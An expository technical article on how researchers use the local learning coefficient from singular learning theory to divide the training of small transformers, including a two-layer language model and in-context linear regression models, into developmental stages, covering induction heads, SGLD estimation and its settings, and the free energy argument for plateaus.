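# Stages in the training of small transformers, as found with the local learning coefficient

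## The models, the tasks and the question

Present-day language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. Training a transformer means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, in many thousands of small steps. The error mostly falls smoothly, but the network gains new abilities along the way, some of them quickly. Since 2024 a small group of researchers has studied whether training divides into stages. They look for the boundaries between stages using a single number, the local learning coefficient (LLC), which describes how much room there is to change the weights around a given setting without raising the error. They study a language model with about 3 million weights and models that do linear regression from examples in their input. These transformers are small enough to retrain within hours and to examine piece by piece.

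### Inside a transformer

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it outputs a probability for every token that might come next. Later studies of small transformers describe the steps in between using terms from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The network first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream, a running total kept at each position. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, so the result stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. A last matrix, the unembedding, turns the final total into a score for each token, and a standard function converts the scores into probabilities.

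Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a vector called the query from the stream at the current position, and a vector called the key from the stream at that position and each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more weight its position gets. The head then takes a weighted average of what those positions hold and adds a transformed version of it to the current position's stream. The heads within a layer work in parallel. Most transformers also have multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each position separately. Elhage and colleagues left these out of their toy models, partly because they had much less success understanding them, and called the omission a major weakness.

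Layer normalization also matters for the regression models. It rescales the stream before it enters a layer. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each entry by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. If the weight for an entry drops to zero, the layer receives only the bias for that entry.

Training uses a measure of error called the loss. For a language model, this is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many positions and measured in nats. A model that spread its probability evenly over 5,000 tokens would have a loss of about 8.5 nats. At each step, the training program takes a batch of sequences, works out which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, and shifts all the weights slightly. Researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints,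 during training so that they can later measure the model at those steps, including with measures devised after the run.

### In-context learning and the induction circuit

In-context learning is a trained model's ability to use earlier parts of its input to predict later parts better, with no change to its weights. A person relies on it when they show a chatbot three worked examples before asking for a fourth. It also occurs in ordinary text, where tokens late in a passage are easier to predict than tokens near the beginning. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, measured it in this second sense, as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a passage.

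In small attention-only models, most of this ability comes from one mechanism, a pair of attention heads in different layers. Both papers illustrate it with the first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, in which the name Dursley appears repeatedly. Suppose the tokenizer splits the name into "D", "urs" and "ley".

1. When the name first occurs, a head in the first layer copies information from each token into the position after it. The stream at "urs" now also holds a record that "D" came just before. This is the previous-token head.
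2. Some lines later the text reaches another "D". A head in the second layer, the induction head, computes its query from this "D" and compares it with the records at earlier positions.
3. The record at the old "urs" matches. The head attends to that position and copies the token there, which raises the probability that "urs" comes next. At the new "urs" the same steps bring up "ley".

The two heads together form an induction circuit. If token B followed token A earlier in the text, the circuit makes B more likely after a new A, whatever A and B are. It therefore works even on repeated strings of random tokens, where a memorized table of common phrases would be useless, and Olsson and colleagues used such strings to identify induction heads. A one-layer transformer cannot form the circuit, because a single head scores a position using only the token there and the token it attends from. Without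 the record left by an earlier head, the token before "urs" cannot affect the score. The circuit can also make predictions worse. "Dursley" follows both earlier occurrences of "Mrs" in the paragraph, and the model with the circuit predicted the first "Mrs Potter" worse than the model without it.

The formation of this circuit became the best-known sudden change in transformer training because Olsson and colleagues could see it in so many ways at once. They followed 34 transformers through training. In the models with more than one layer, in-context learning developed in a narrow window, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, which for the large models was the first one or two per cent of the run. Before the window, the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats easier to predict than the 50th. Afterwards the gap was about 0.4 nats, equivalent to giving the right token about one and a half times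 the probability, and it stayed there for the rest of training in models of very different sizes. Induction heads formed in the same window. The loss curve also had a bump there, the only place where it did not flatten out steadily. A visible bump is unusual because the loss is an average over so many tokens that learning arithmetic, for example, would hardly show.

Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture in one experiment so that each key could blend in the key of the previous token, which meant the model no longer needed a previous-token head. One-layer models then acquired in-context learning, and deeper models acquired it earlier than before. In another experiment, they removed individual heads from trained models. Removing induction heads from small attention-only models eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. They did not run this test on large models, where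 they relied mainly on correlation. All their models saw the same text in the same order, except in the runs that varied the dataset. Their case is strongest for two-layer attention-only models, the type used in the later work on stages. They also thought the episode deserved close study for safety reasons, because if abilities can form abruptly during training, undesired behaviour might too.

### Looking for changes without a known target

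The discovery of the phase change depended on earlier work by Elhage and colleagues, who had analyzed a two-layer model and learned what an induction head does. Later researchers could therefore write a score for induction heads and plot it over training. Such a score, built to follow one known mechanism while it forms, is called a progress measure. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) contains a simple example. The model has to label an item by copying the label of a matching item earlier in the input, and a head's "induction strength" is its attention to the correct label minus its attention to the incorrect one. By this score, induction circuits formed just when the loss dropped suddenly to nearly zero.

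Such a measure is easy to interpret, but it misses everything else that changes during training, and other experiments suggest that there are more changes to find. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* reports that transformers pass through several phases as they learn to predict sequences from Markov chains, in which each token depends only on the one before. They first make uniform predictions, then use how often single tokens occur in the input, and then switch rapidly to the correct statistics of token pairs. The simpler solution appears to delay the better one. *Beyond Induction Heads* describes several phases, each with its own circuit, in a task where the model must infer from examples what it is supposed to do. In tasks like the Markov chains, a researcher can list the plausible strategies beforehand and check which one the model is using, but nobody can write such a list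 for ordinary text.

The question is whether one can divide a training run into meaningful stages without knowing in advance what to look for. The first main study to try this with the LLC was *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, first posted in February 2024 and published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues estimated the LLC at many checkpoints, placed a boundary wherever the curve levelled off, and only then looked for what had changed between boundaries. They present the LLC as an "unsupervised" alternative to progress measures, because computing it requires no theory of the mechanism.

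Progress measures are still needed, because a bend in the LLC curve doesn't show what has changed inside the network. To find out, Hoogland and colleagues used scores for particular behaviours and particular heads, several of them taken from the work on induction. A stage counts as "meaningful" if such scores change in step with its boundaries, which were drawn without using them. This test is weaker than it may sound, because a network changes in many ways at once during training, and a researcher with enough scores will find one that changes in almost any stretch of the run.

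The second main study, *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, January 2025), concentrates on a single transition, from a general solution to a memorizing one. All four of its authors had also worked on the first study, so the agreement between the two is not an independent replication. Most of the work comes from Timaeus, an AI safety research organization, and its collaborators at the University of Melbourne and elsewhere.

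### Two settings for the experiments

Hoogland and colleagues trained one model on text and one on synthetic regression problems.

| | Language model | Regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 3,355,016 | 51,717 |
| Layers | 2, attention only | 2, each with attention and an MLP |
| Attention heads per layer | 8 | 4 |
| Width of the residual stream | 256 | 64 |
| One training sequence | 1,024 tokens of text | 8 pairs of an input x and an output y |
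| Sequences per step | 100 | 256 |
| Training steps | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) | 0.05 | none |
| Checkpoints saved | 5,000 | 190 |

The language model learned next-token prediction on a subset of the Pile, a public collection of about 800 gigabytes of varied text. It trained on about 5 billion tokens and saw each sequence once. To keep the model small, its vocabulary was limited to 5,000 tokens, a tenth of the usual size for the tokenizer it derives from. Hoogland and colleagues chose the two-layer attention-only design so they could compare their results with those of Elhage and Olsson. This lets them test the method on a known event, the formation of the induction circuit. If the LLC curve showed no sign of that event, there would be little reason to trust it about anything else.

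The regression model is trained on numerical data rather than text. To make one training sequence, the program draws a hidden vector t with four components from a normal distribution. It then draws eight inputs, x₁ to x₈, which also have four components each, and computes for each the output y = t·x plus random noise with variance 0.125. The model receives x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on, and must predict the y that follows each x. If the vectors had one component instead of four, a sequence might begin with the pairs (1, 2.1) and (−2, −3.9). t would then appear to be close to 2, so a good prediction for x = 3 would be about 6. The loss is the squared error of the predictions, averaged over all eight positions.

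Every sequence has a new t, so the model cannot store the answers in its weights and has to work out t from the pairs it is given. This makes the task a simple form of in-context learning. Its advantage over text is that the best possible prediction at each position can be derived from theory and compared with the model's. Without using the examples, a model could do no better than predict zero every time, which gives an average squared error of 4.125. Because of the noise, no predictor can have an average squared error below 0.125.

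Carroll and colleagues enlarged this setting. Their main model has 2.65 million weights, the vectors have eight components, and each sequence holds sixteen pairs. They also made one important change. Before training, they fixed a set of M vectors and built all the training sequences from those, rather than drawing a new t for every sequence. They call M the task diversity, and they trained separate models with values of M from 1 to 32,768, plus one with an unlimited supply of vectors. With a finite set, a model can lower its loss either by learning to estimate any t from the examples or by memorizing the M vectors and picking out those that fit. The sets are nested, so the first vector belongs to all of them, and every model can be compared on the same sequences built from it.

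## What the local learning coefficient measures and how it is estimated

Both main studies use the LLC, which comes from singular learning theory. The statistician Sumio Watanabe developed this theory for models, such as neural networks, in which many different settings of the weights give the same predictions. His learning coefficient describes a whole class of models. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) defined a local version, which describes the region around a single setting of the weights, and showed how to estimate it in large networks.

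### A rate of shrinking volume

Suppose that w* is a setting of the weights at a local minimum of the loss. The loss here is the population loss, an average over all the data the source could produce rather than over one sample. Some settings close to w* do almost as well. Choose a tolerance ε, and collect all the settings in a small ball around w* whose loss exceeds the minimum by no more than ε. Together they fill a volume V(ε). As the tolerance approaches zero this volume shrinks, and the LLC describes how fast. For small ε,

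V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

Here λ is the LLC, c is a positive constant, and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. In the simplest cases m is 1 and the logarithm drops out, so halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ. A minimum with a low λ is highly degenerate. The volume shrinks slowly as the tolerance tightens, so many nearby settings still pass when the tolerance is strict.

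Lau and colleagues also express this in bits. Singling out a region that fills half of the ball takes one bit of information, a quarter takes two, and so on. The LLC is the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small. They call it a measure of complexity because a solution with a high LLC needs more precise weights.

### Exact cases

With a single weight, the volume is a length. If the loss is w², it stays within ε of its minimum when w lies between −√ε and √ε. The length of that interval is proportional to ε^(1/2), so the LLC is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the length is proportional to ε^(1/4), so the LLC is 1/4. A weight that does not affect the loss can take any value in the neighbourhood, however small ε is, and adds nothing to the LLC. When the loss is a sum of terms that each involve a different weight, their contributions to the LLC add up.

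The table applies this to losses with three weights. Its last two columns give the trace and rank of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which is usually used to measure how sharply a loss curves. The trace is the sum of the curvatures, and the rank is the number of independent directions with nonzero curvature. Hoogland and colleagues use most of these losses as examples.

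| Loss near the minimum | LLC | Volume left when ε falls to a sixteenth | Hessian trace | Hessian rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² + w₃² | 3/2 | 1/64 | 6 | 3 |
| 100w₁² + w₂² + w₃² | 3/2 | 1/64 | 204 | 3 |
| w₁² + w₂² (w₃ unused) | 1 | 1/16 | 4 | 2 |
| w₁² + w₂² + w₃⁴ | 5/4 | 1/32 | 4 | 2 |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ | 1 | 1/16 | 2 | 1 |

Multiplying w₁² by 100 makes the region of good settings ten times narrower in one direction, so it has a tenth of the volume at every tolerance. As the tolerance shrinks, the volume still falls at the same rate as before. Only the constant c changes, and the LLC stays at 3/2. Hoogland and colleagues therefore advise against picturing a low LLC as a broad basin. The LLC depends on how the basin's width changes as the height goes to zero, whereas curvature measures the width at a given height.

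If the loss is quadratic in every direction, the LLC is half the number of weights, its maximum. Each unused direction lowers the LLC by 1/2, and each direction in which the loss is quartic instead of quadratic lowers it by 1/4. The LLC is therefore something like a count of the weights in use, where a weight can count partially.

In a neural network, the weights of successive layers multiply each other, which produces stronger kinds of degeneracy. The loss w₁²w₂⁴ is zero whenever either weight is zero. Its LLC is 1/4, compared with 1/2 for the sum w₁⁴ + w₂⁴. Products can also add a logarithmic factor to the area where the loss is at most ε. For w₁²w₂² in a square around the origin, this area is proportional to √ε · (2 + log 1/ε), so the LLC is 1/2 and the multiplicity is 2.

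### What the Hessian leaves out

For a non-degenerate minimum, the Hessian contains all the information needed. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) gives volume formulas for both non-degenerate and degenerate minima. In the non-degenerate case, the volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) divided by the square root of the Hessian's determinant, where d is the number of weights. The determinant is the product of the curvatures, so a single flat direction makes it zero and the formula fails.

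The trace jumps from 6 to 204 between the first two losses in the table, although their LLCs are equal, because the steepest directions dominate it and the flat ones add nothing. The largest curvature, another common statistic, has the same fault. The rank reflects flat directions, but it doesn't distinguish a quartic direction from an unused weight. For example, the rank is 2 for both w₁² + w₂² and w₁² + w₂² + w₃⁴, while the LLC rises from 1 to 5/4. All second derivatives of w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and w₁²w₂⁴ are zero at the origin, so no statistic computed from the Hessian there can distinguish them.

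Lau and colleagues also prove that the LLC, unlike curvature, does not change under a smooth, invertible change of coordinates, so rewriting the same model with rescaled weights does not affect its LLC. The LLC does depend on the data, because the data determine which weight changes affect the loss.

### From a volume to an average loss

Computing the LLC exactly requires an algebraic procedure called resolution of singularities, which is out of reach for almost any real network. The estimator of Lau and colleagues replaces it with sampling. It perturbs the weights at random around the checkpoint and measures how much the loss rises on average:

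estimated LLC = nβ × (mean loss of the sampled weights − loss at the checkpoint).

The samples come from a probability distribution called the localized posterior, in which the density at a setting w is proportional to

exp(−nβ · ℓ(w) − (γ/2) · ‖w − w*‖²).

The first term makes settings with a high loss ℓ, measured on n data points, less likely. The strength of this effect depends on the inverse temperature β only through the product nβ, which is the effective inverse temperature. The second term makes settings far from the checkpoint less likely, to a degree that depends on the localization strength γ. In a direction where the loss is flat, the samples spread around the checkpoint with a standard deviation of 1/√γ.

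The mean loss can be used to estimate how fast the volume shrinks as the tolerance ε decreases. If we ignore γ and assume that the volume within tolerance ε is proportional to ε^λ, then the volume at an excess loss of exactly ε is proportional to the derivative, ε^(λ−1). The sampler weights this volume by exp(−nβε), so the mean excess loss is λ/(nβ), and multiplying by nβ gives λ. A more degenerate region contains more settings with a small excess loss, which lowers the mean.

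Lau and colleagues reach the same formula through the free energy, the negative log of a region's unnormalized posterior mass. For large n, this is approximately n times the loss at the minimum plus the LLC times log n. They estimate the free energy by averaging n times the loss over samples taken at β = 1/log n, an approach that Watanabe introduced. Subtracting n times the minimum loss and dividing by log n gives the LLC estimate. Hitchcock and Hoogland state the supporting theorem, that the estimate is unbiased in the limit of infinite data if β is a constant divided by log n. The theorem assumes perfect samples from a bounded neighbourhood of a minimum. In practice, the pull towards the checkpoint replaces the boundary, and a mid-training checkpoint is generally not at a minimum.

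The theory also requires the loss to be the negative log-likelihood of independent observations. The training losses don't meet this requirement, because they average over predictions from overlapping stretches of the same sequence. Hoogland and colleagues tested how much this affects the estimate by repeating it with a proper likelihood on checkpoints of the regression model. Both versions put the checkpoints in the same order, and their values were nearly the same except at the last checkpoint, where the training loss gave a higher estimate.

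### Drawing the samples

The remaining task is to sample settings of several million weights from the localized posterior, using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). SGLD is based on Langevin diffusion, which models a particle that slides downhill while random collisions jostle it. Over a long enough run, the particle visits each place with a probability that depends on its height. SGLD imitates this motion in discrete steps and calculates the slope at each step from a small batch of data.

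1. Start a chain with the weights of the checkpoint, w*.
2. Draw a batch of sequences, and compute the loss and its gradient at the current weights w.
3. Change the weights by (η/2) · (−nβ · gradient + γ · (w* − w)) + noise, where η is the step size. The first term moves the weights downhill, and the second pulls them back towards the checkpoint. The noise is a separate random number for each weight, drawn from a normal distribution with variance η.
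4. Record the loss on the batch, which the program has computed anyway, and go back to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of steps, discard the early part of the chain if it had not yet settled down. Average the recorded losses over the rest and over several independent chains, subtract the loss at the checkpoint, and multiply by nβ.

Apart from the noise and the pull, each step is an ordinary training step. The signs above follow Lau and colleagues. Hoogland and colleagues print the update without the minus sign on the gradient, which taken literally would move the weights toward higher loss. They also write γ/2 where Lau and colleagues write γ.

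The estimate is meaningful only if the settings are right. If the gradient term is too large for the step size, the weights and the estimate can diverge. If the steps are too small, the chain ends before the average has settled. If γ, the strength of the pull toward the checkpoint, is too small, the chain may escape to weights with a lower loss than the checkpoint, and the estimate can turn negative. Hoogland and colleagues check for these failures by plotting each chain's running estimate against the number of steps. They advise making γ as small as possible without allowing such escapes.

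No theorem guarantees that SGLD samples correctly in a network. According to Hitchcock and Hoogland, the existing proofs require a limit on how fast the gradient grows with distance, and degenerate losses tend to break that limit. For some of these losses, even the version of the method that uses all the data at each step provably diverges. The evidence for SGLD comes instead from tests on deep linear networks, for which Miki Aoyagi has derived the exact coefficients. These networks multiply their input by several matrices in a row with nothing in between. The whole network computes a linear function, but many different sets of matrices have the same product, so its minima are degenerate. Lau and colleagues found that the estimates closely matched the exact coefficients in networks of up to 100 million weights, both at minima they constructed and at minima found by training. Hitchcock and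 Hoogland later compared five samplers on a similar test. The most accurate was a variant of SGLD that adapts the step size to each weight, unlike the version in the steps above.

This is good evidence that the method can work in a degenerate landscape of realistic size, but weaker evidence about transformers, for which nobody has exact values to compare against.

### The published settings

Hoogland and colleagues used different settings for their two models. The values here come from the third version of their paper.

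| | Language model | Regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Chains per checkpoint | 20 | 10 |
| Steps per chain | 200 | 5,000, with the first 1,000 discarded |
| Step size | 0.001 | 0.0003 |
| Localization strength γ | 100 | 13.3 |
| Effective inverse temperature nβ | 21.7 | 66.7 |
| Sequences per batch | 100 | 1,024 |
| Computing time for a training run | about 200 hours on one A100 graphics processor | up to 72 processor-hours |

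The procedure takes much more computation than training. Sampling at 5,000 checkpoints of the language model, with 20 chains of 200 steps each, takes 20 million steps. That is 400 times as many as the training run, with batches of the same size. For further runs of the language model, the researchers used fewer chains, which reduced the time to about two hours per run on a TPU, Google's specialized processor.

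They also reset the random seed before each checkpoint, so the chains at every checkpoint receive the same noise and the same batches in the same order. Chance then affects neighbouring checkpoints similarly, which makes the curve smoother. In their comparison, the curve had the same overall shape without this step, and the difference was barely visible except late in training.

The paper's reported settings are inconsistent, which matters to anyone repeating the measurements. In the second version, the text gives the language model's localization strength as 100 and the table gives 200. The third version gives 100 in both places. For the regression model, the second version lists combinations of settings rather than individual settings. These imply an nβ of about 67, which the third version confirms. But both versions state that nβ is the batch size divided by its natural logarithm. The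 language model follows this rule, since its batch size of 100 divided by 4.6 is 21.7. For the regression model's batches of 1,024 sequences, the rule would give about 148, more than twice the listed value.

The regression model's localization strength is less clear. According to the second version, each step moves the weights back by 1 per cent of their distance from the checkpoint. With the third version's γ of 13.3, they move back by 0.1 per cent under that version's update formula and 0.2 per cent under the formula of Lau and colleagues. None of this shows that the published curves are wrong. An error in only the final formula's multiplier would stretch or shrink the whole curve, which would still level off at the same steps. But nβ and γ also determine where the sampler goes, so a replication with the wrong values could produce a curve of a different shape.

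### What a change in the estimate means

Dividing an estimated LLC by nβ turns it back into a loss. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, describe the result as the typical deviation in loss under perturbations that are likely according to the local posterior. In the language model's case it is in nats. The curve for that model includes a rise of 26.4 and a fall of 1.57. With nβ at 21.7:

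- A rise of 26.4 means that the sampler's perturbations add about 1.2 nats more to the loss than they did before (26.4 / 21.7). They cut the probability of the right token by a further factor of about 3.4, on a geometric average.
- A fall of 1.57 means that they add about 0.07 nats less (1.57 / 21.7), which is a difference of some 7 per cent in that probability.

For the regression model, the division gives squared error, so a change of 10 in the estimated LLC corresponds to a squared error of 0.15, slightly more than the 0.125 that noise in the data contributes to the loss.

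These conversions also show how far the estimated LLC is from the theoretical one. The theoretical LLC of the language model could be as high as half its number of weights, or 1.68 million. An estimate of that size at these settings would require the perturbations to add about 77,000 nats to the loss, whereas uniform guessing gives a loss of only 8.5 nats. The theoretical LLC is a limit as the tolerance goes to zero, while the estimate describes a much coarser scale, at which perturbations may raise the loss by a nat or more.

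Much of this gap comes from the choice of nβ. The default rule sets nβ to n/log n, where n is the number of training sequences, which would give about 324,000 for the language model's 5 million sequences. Hoogland and colleagues chose a far smaller value for practical reasons. A large nβ requires a smaller step size, and eventually the gradient overwhelms the noise. Sampling then needs larger batches and longer chains.

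Localization also lowers the estimate, by an amount that can be calculated exactly for a quadratic loss. A direction with curvature h should contribute 1/2, but with localization it contributes 1/2 multiplied by nβh/(nβh + γ). Steeply curved directions still contribute almost 1/2, but the pull towards the checkpoint greatly reduces the contribution of gently curved ones. For example, the loss w₁² + w₂² + w₃² has an LLC of exactly 3/2, but perfect sampling would give an estimate of 0.45 with the language model's settings and 1.36 with the regression model's. Under the language model's settings, multiplying w₁² by 100 raises the estimate from 0.45 to 0.79, even though this change in curvature leaves the theoretical LLC at 3/2.

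An estimated LLC of 50, for example, therefore has no meaning without the settings that produced it, and a higher estimate for the language model than for the regression model does not show that the language model is more complex. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports that a locked sampler configuration did not transfer to a small trained network, where it gave an estimate of 157 with an uncertainty of 57.

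LLC estimates are more reliable for comparisons under fixed settings than as absolute values. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, consider the estimates valid for ranking minima and similar points by degeneracy, but warn that correct absolute values can be hard to obtain. Lau and colleagues likewise recommend comparing relative values between models that share a context, varying one factor at a time. Checkpoints from a single training run are well suited to this because they differ only in their weights, while the architecture, data and sampler stay the same. However, the formula for quadratic losses shows that the estimate could rise between two checkpoints just because the loss had become steeper in some directions, even if the theoretical LLC had not changed.

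## Why a plateau is taken to mark a boundary between stages

The estimates from one training run, all made with the same settings, form a curve. Hoogland and colleagues divide training into stages wherever the curve levels off. The idea comes from Bayesian statistics, where singular learning theory describes learning as a series of jumps between solutions. Applying it to a network trained by gradient steps requires several further assumptions, some better supported than others.

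### The rule

Single estimates are noisy, so Hoogland and colleagues first smooth the curve with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a curve through noisy points by assuming that neighbouring points have similar values. They then compute the slope of the smoothed curve with respect to the logarithm of the training step, and mark a boundary in two situations:

- The slope is zero because the curve turns, at a peak or a trough.
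- The curve continues in the same direction but almost levels off on the way. The slope may never quite reach zero, so they accept a point if the absolute slope is below a chosen tolerance and has a local minimum there. Without the second condition, one flat stretch could produce a whole row of boundaries.

Researchers measure the slope against the logarithm of the step number because both the loss and the LLC change more slowly as training goes on. This slope is the ordinary slope multiplied by the step number, so a rise of 0.001 per step counts as 0.9 at step 900 and as 17 at step 17,000. The curve's peaks and troughs stay at the same steps, but a late pause must be flatter to count as a plateau. The result also depends on the smoothing, the tolerance and the spacing of checkpoints. Once a researcher has fixed these, a program can find the boundaries without further judgement.

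Hoogland and colleagues number the language model's stages LM1 to LM5 and those of the linear regression model LR1 to LR5. The table lists the boundaries they found, with the net change in the estimated LLC over the stage on either side. The last column follows from the signs of those changes.

| Boundary | Step | Change before | Change after | Kind of plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 to LM2 | 900 | +26.4 | +22.5 | pause in a rise |
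| LM2 to LM3 | 6,500 | +22.5 | −1.57 | peak |
| LM3 to LM4 | 8,500 | −1.57 | +8.62 | trough |
| LM4 to LM5 | 17,000 | +8.62 | +1.77 | pause in a rise |
| LR1 to LR2 | 1,000 | +21.4 | +149 | pause in a rise |
| LR2 to LR3 | 40,000 | +149 | −12.3 | peak |
| LR3 to LR4 | 126,000 | −12.3 | −44.1 | pause in a fall |
| LR4 to LR5 | 320,000 | −44.1 | +3.56 | trough |

A plateau in the LLC means that the degeneracy of the surrounding landscape has stopped changing. The model's predictions may still be improving, unlike during a plateau in the loss, because the LLC estimator subtracts the checkpoint's own loss. In both models the loss fell during every stage. The regression model's loss curve clearly shows the boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000, but the language model's boundaries do not stand out in its loss curve.

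A stage in Hoogland and colleagues' sense runs from one plateau to the next, so it corresponds to what is usually called a "transition" in studies of smaller models. In those studies, a "phase" is usually the time a model spends on a plateau, so "stage" and "phase" can be confused.

### The free energy formula

A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over all settings of the weights. It starts with a prior distribution and, after seeing n samples, multiplies the prior density at each setting w by exp(−n · ℓ(w)), where ℓ is the average loss on those samples. Rescaling the result so that it totals one gives the posterior. A region's free energy is the negative log of its mass before this rescaling, so a region with lower free energy holds more of the posterior.

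The previous section's approximate formula for the free energy follows from the volume law. If the lowest loss in a region is L, we can write the loss at any other setting there as L + ε.

1. The weighting factor splits into exp(−nL), which is the same for the whole region, and exp(−nε).
2. The factor exp(−nε) is close to 1 where ε is much smaller than 1/n, and close to 0 where ε is much larger. It works like a soft cutoff at a tolerance of 1/n.
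3. The mass is therefore roughly exp(−nL) times the volume of settings within that tolerance. In the simplest cases this volume is proportional to (1/n)^λ, where λ is the LLC.
4. Taking the negative log gives

free energy ≈ nL + λ · log n + constant.

Watanabe proved a precise version of the formula under technical conditions, with remaining terms that grow no faster than log log n. The constant includes the effect of the prior. A region can have low free energy because it is accurate (low loss) or because it is simple (low LLC). The loss is multiplied by n and the LLC only by log n, so the loss matters more as the amount of data grows.

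### A crossover between two solutions

For example, a simple solution might have a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 20, and a complex one a loss of 0.40 and an LLC of 60. If the constants are equal, the free energies match when 0.10 · n = 40 · log n, or n/log n = 400, which happens when n is about 3,200.

| Samples n | Free energy, simple solution | Free energy, complex solution | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
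| 1,000 | 638 | 814 | overwhelmingly for the simple one |
| 3,200 | 1,761 | 1,764 | 17 to 1 for the simple one |
| 3,300 | 1,812 | 1,806 | about 380 to 1 for the complex one |
| 10,000 | 5,184 | 4,553 | overwhelmingly for the complex one |

The odds depend exponentially on the difference in free energy, so a hundred extra samples are enough to reverse them. The loss of the posterior's favoured solution also drops abruptly, from 0.50 to 0.40, although each solution's free energy is a smooth function of n. With many solutions, the posterior can go through a sequence of such switches as n grows. In Watanabe's theory, this sequence is called the singular learning process.

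The LLC rises at the switch in this example, and the argument generally predicts a rise. If a region had both a lower loss and a lower LLC than its rival, its free energy would be lower at every n, and there would be no crossover. A difference in the constants could still produce one, but mainly when n is small. Hoogland and colleagues illustrate a switch to a region with a lower loss and a higher LLC, but then call a sequence of such switches a movement between "increasingly degenerate" neighbourhoods. A higher LLC means less degeneracy, so the neighbourhoods in their example become less degenerate with each switch. Their example therefore does not explain LM3, LR3 and LR4, the stages in which the estimated LLC falls, and they acknowledge that these stages lack a full theoretical account.

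### The argument for the rule

To get from the posterior to a rule for cutting up a training run, one has to accept four claims:

1. As data accumulate, a Bayesian posterior moves from one region of weights to another in jumps.
2. Training by gradient steps moves between solutions in a similar way.
3. Between two such changes there is a pause, during which the weights stay near one solution.
4. The estimated LLC changes when the solution changes and levels off during the pause.

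*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes the general approach behind this reasoning, which is to model the optimizer as an idealized Bayesian learner, use singular learning theory to predict stages, and then test the predictions on networks trained in the usual way. The Bayesian theory here supplies hypotheses about training that only experiments can confirm.

### Jumps in the posterior of a small autoencoder

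The free energy formula is exact only in the limit of large n, but a crossover happens at a finite n, so experiments are needed to check whether the formula describes a real posterior there. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) tested this on a network with only 18 weights.

The network is an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. The input is six numbers, only one of which is nonzero, and the network compresses them to two. It represents each of the six inputs by an arrow in the plane. In its best-known solutions, some or all of the arrows point to the corners of a regular polygon. The pentagon solution uses five arrows and leaves out the sixth input. It has a loss of 0.06874 and an LLC of 7. The hexagon uses all six arrows and has a loss of 0.04819 and an LLC of 8.5. Its LLC is 1.5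 higher because three weights that can vary in the pentagon without affecting the loss are fixed in the hexagon, and each adds 1/2. These weights are the two coordinates of the sixth arrow and an associated bias.

With these values and a constant of about 2.75 for the effect of the prior, the equation predicts a crossover from pentagons to hexagons at n = 601. Chen and colleagues then sampled the actual posterior for a range of n, using ten datasets for each, and classified the samples by shape. The posterior shifted from pentagons to hexagons between n = 600 and n = 700, as predicted. Without the constant, the equation gives a crossover near n = 445, so terms that become negligible for large n still matter at this size. Below about n = 400, the classification was too uncertain to test the equation.

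This is good evidence for jumps in a posterior when the relevant solutions and their exact LLCs are known. For transformers, nobody has a list of the competing solutions or their theoretical LLCs, so a comparable prediction is not possible.

### Training does not sample a posterior

The formula depends on the number of samples, n, not the number of training steps. When a model sees each example once, as the language model does, multiplying steps by the batch size gives the number of samples, but this only changes the units. The posterior distributes probability over all regions of weight space at every n, whereas an optimizer changes a single setting of the weights a little at a time. It may never reach a better solution that is far away or behind a barrier of high loss.

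According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), the theory is exact for Bayesian learning but does not apply directly to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which trains on noisy gradients from small batches. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) treats it as an open question whether an extended notion of singularity could explain how SGD moves among nearly optimal weights. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) tries to connect Bayesian learning and SGD by modelling SGD as a kind of fractal diffusion and using LLC estimates.

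For the transformers, the crossover equation can suggest the direction of a change but not when it happens. In the published figures for the language model, the loss fell by 1.22 and the estimated LLC rose by 22.5 over LM2. Putting these into the equation gives an n/log n of about 18, which makes n about 80 sequences, but the model had seen 650,000 by the end of LM2. Part of the discrepancy comes from the estimated LLC, which is far below any plausible theoretical value, and nobody knows what the theoretical values would give.

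In the autoencoder experiments, Chen and colleagues also ran ordinary training, using SGD on a fixed set of 1,000 examples. They started near a four-armed solution so that training would be likely to pass through solutions with a high loss. The loss curves had plateaus at values that matched known solutions. When a transition occurred, the loss dropped and the estimated LLC jumped, a pattern they call "opposing staircases". Most of their 30 runs with different random seeds had no transition. In another 400 runs, started from samples of the posterior at n = 100, the plateaus again matched known solutions, and those with a lower loss had a higher estimated LLC.

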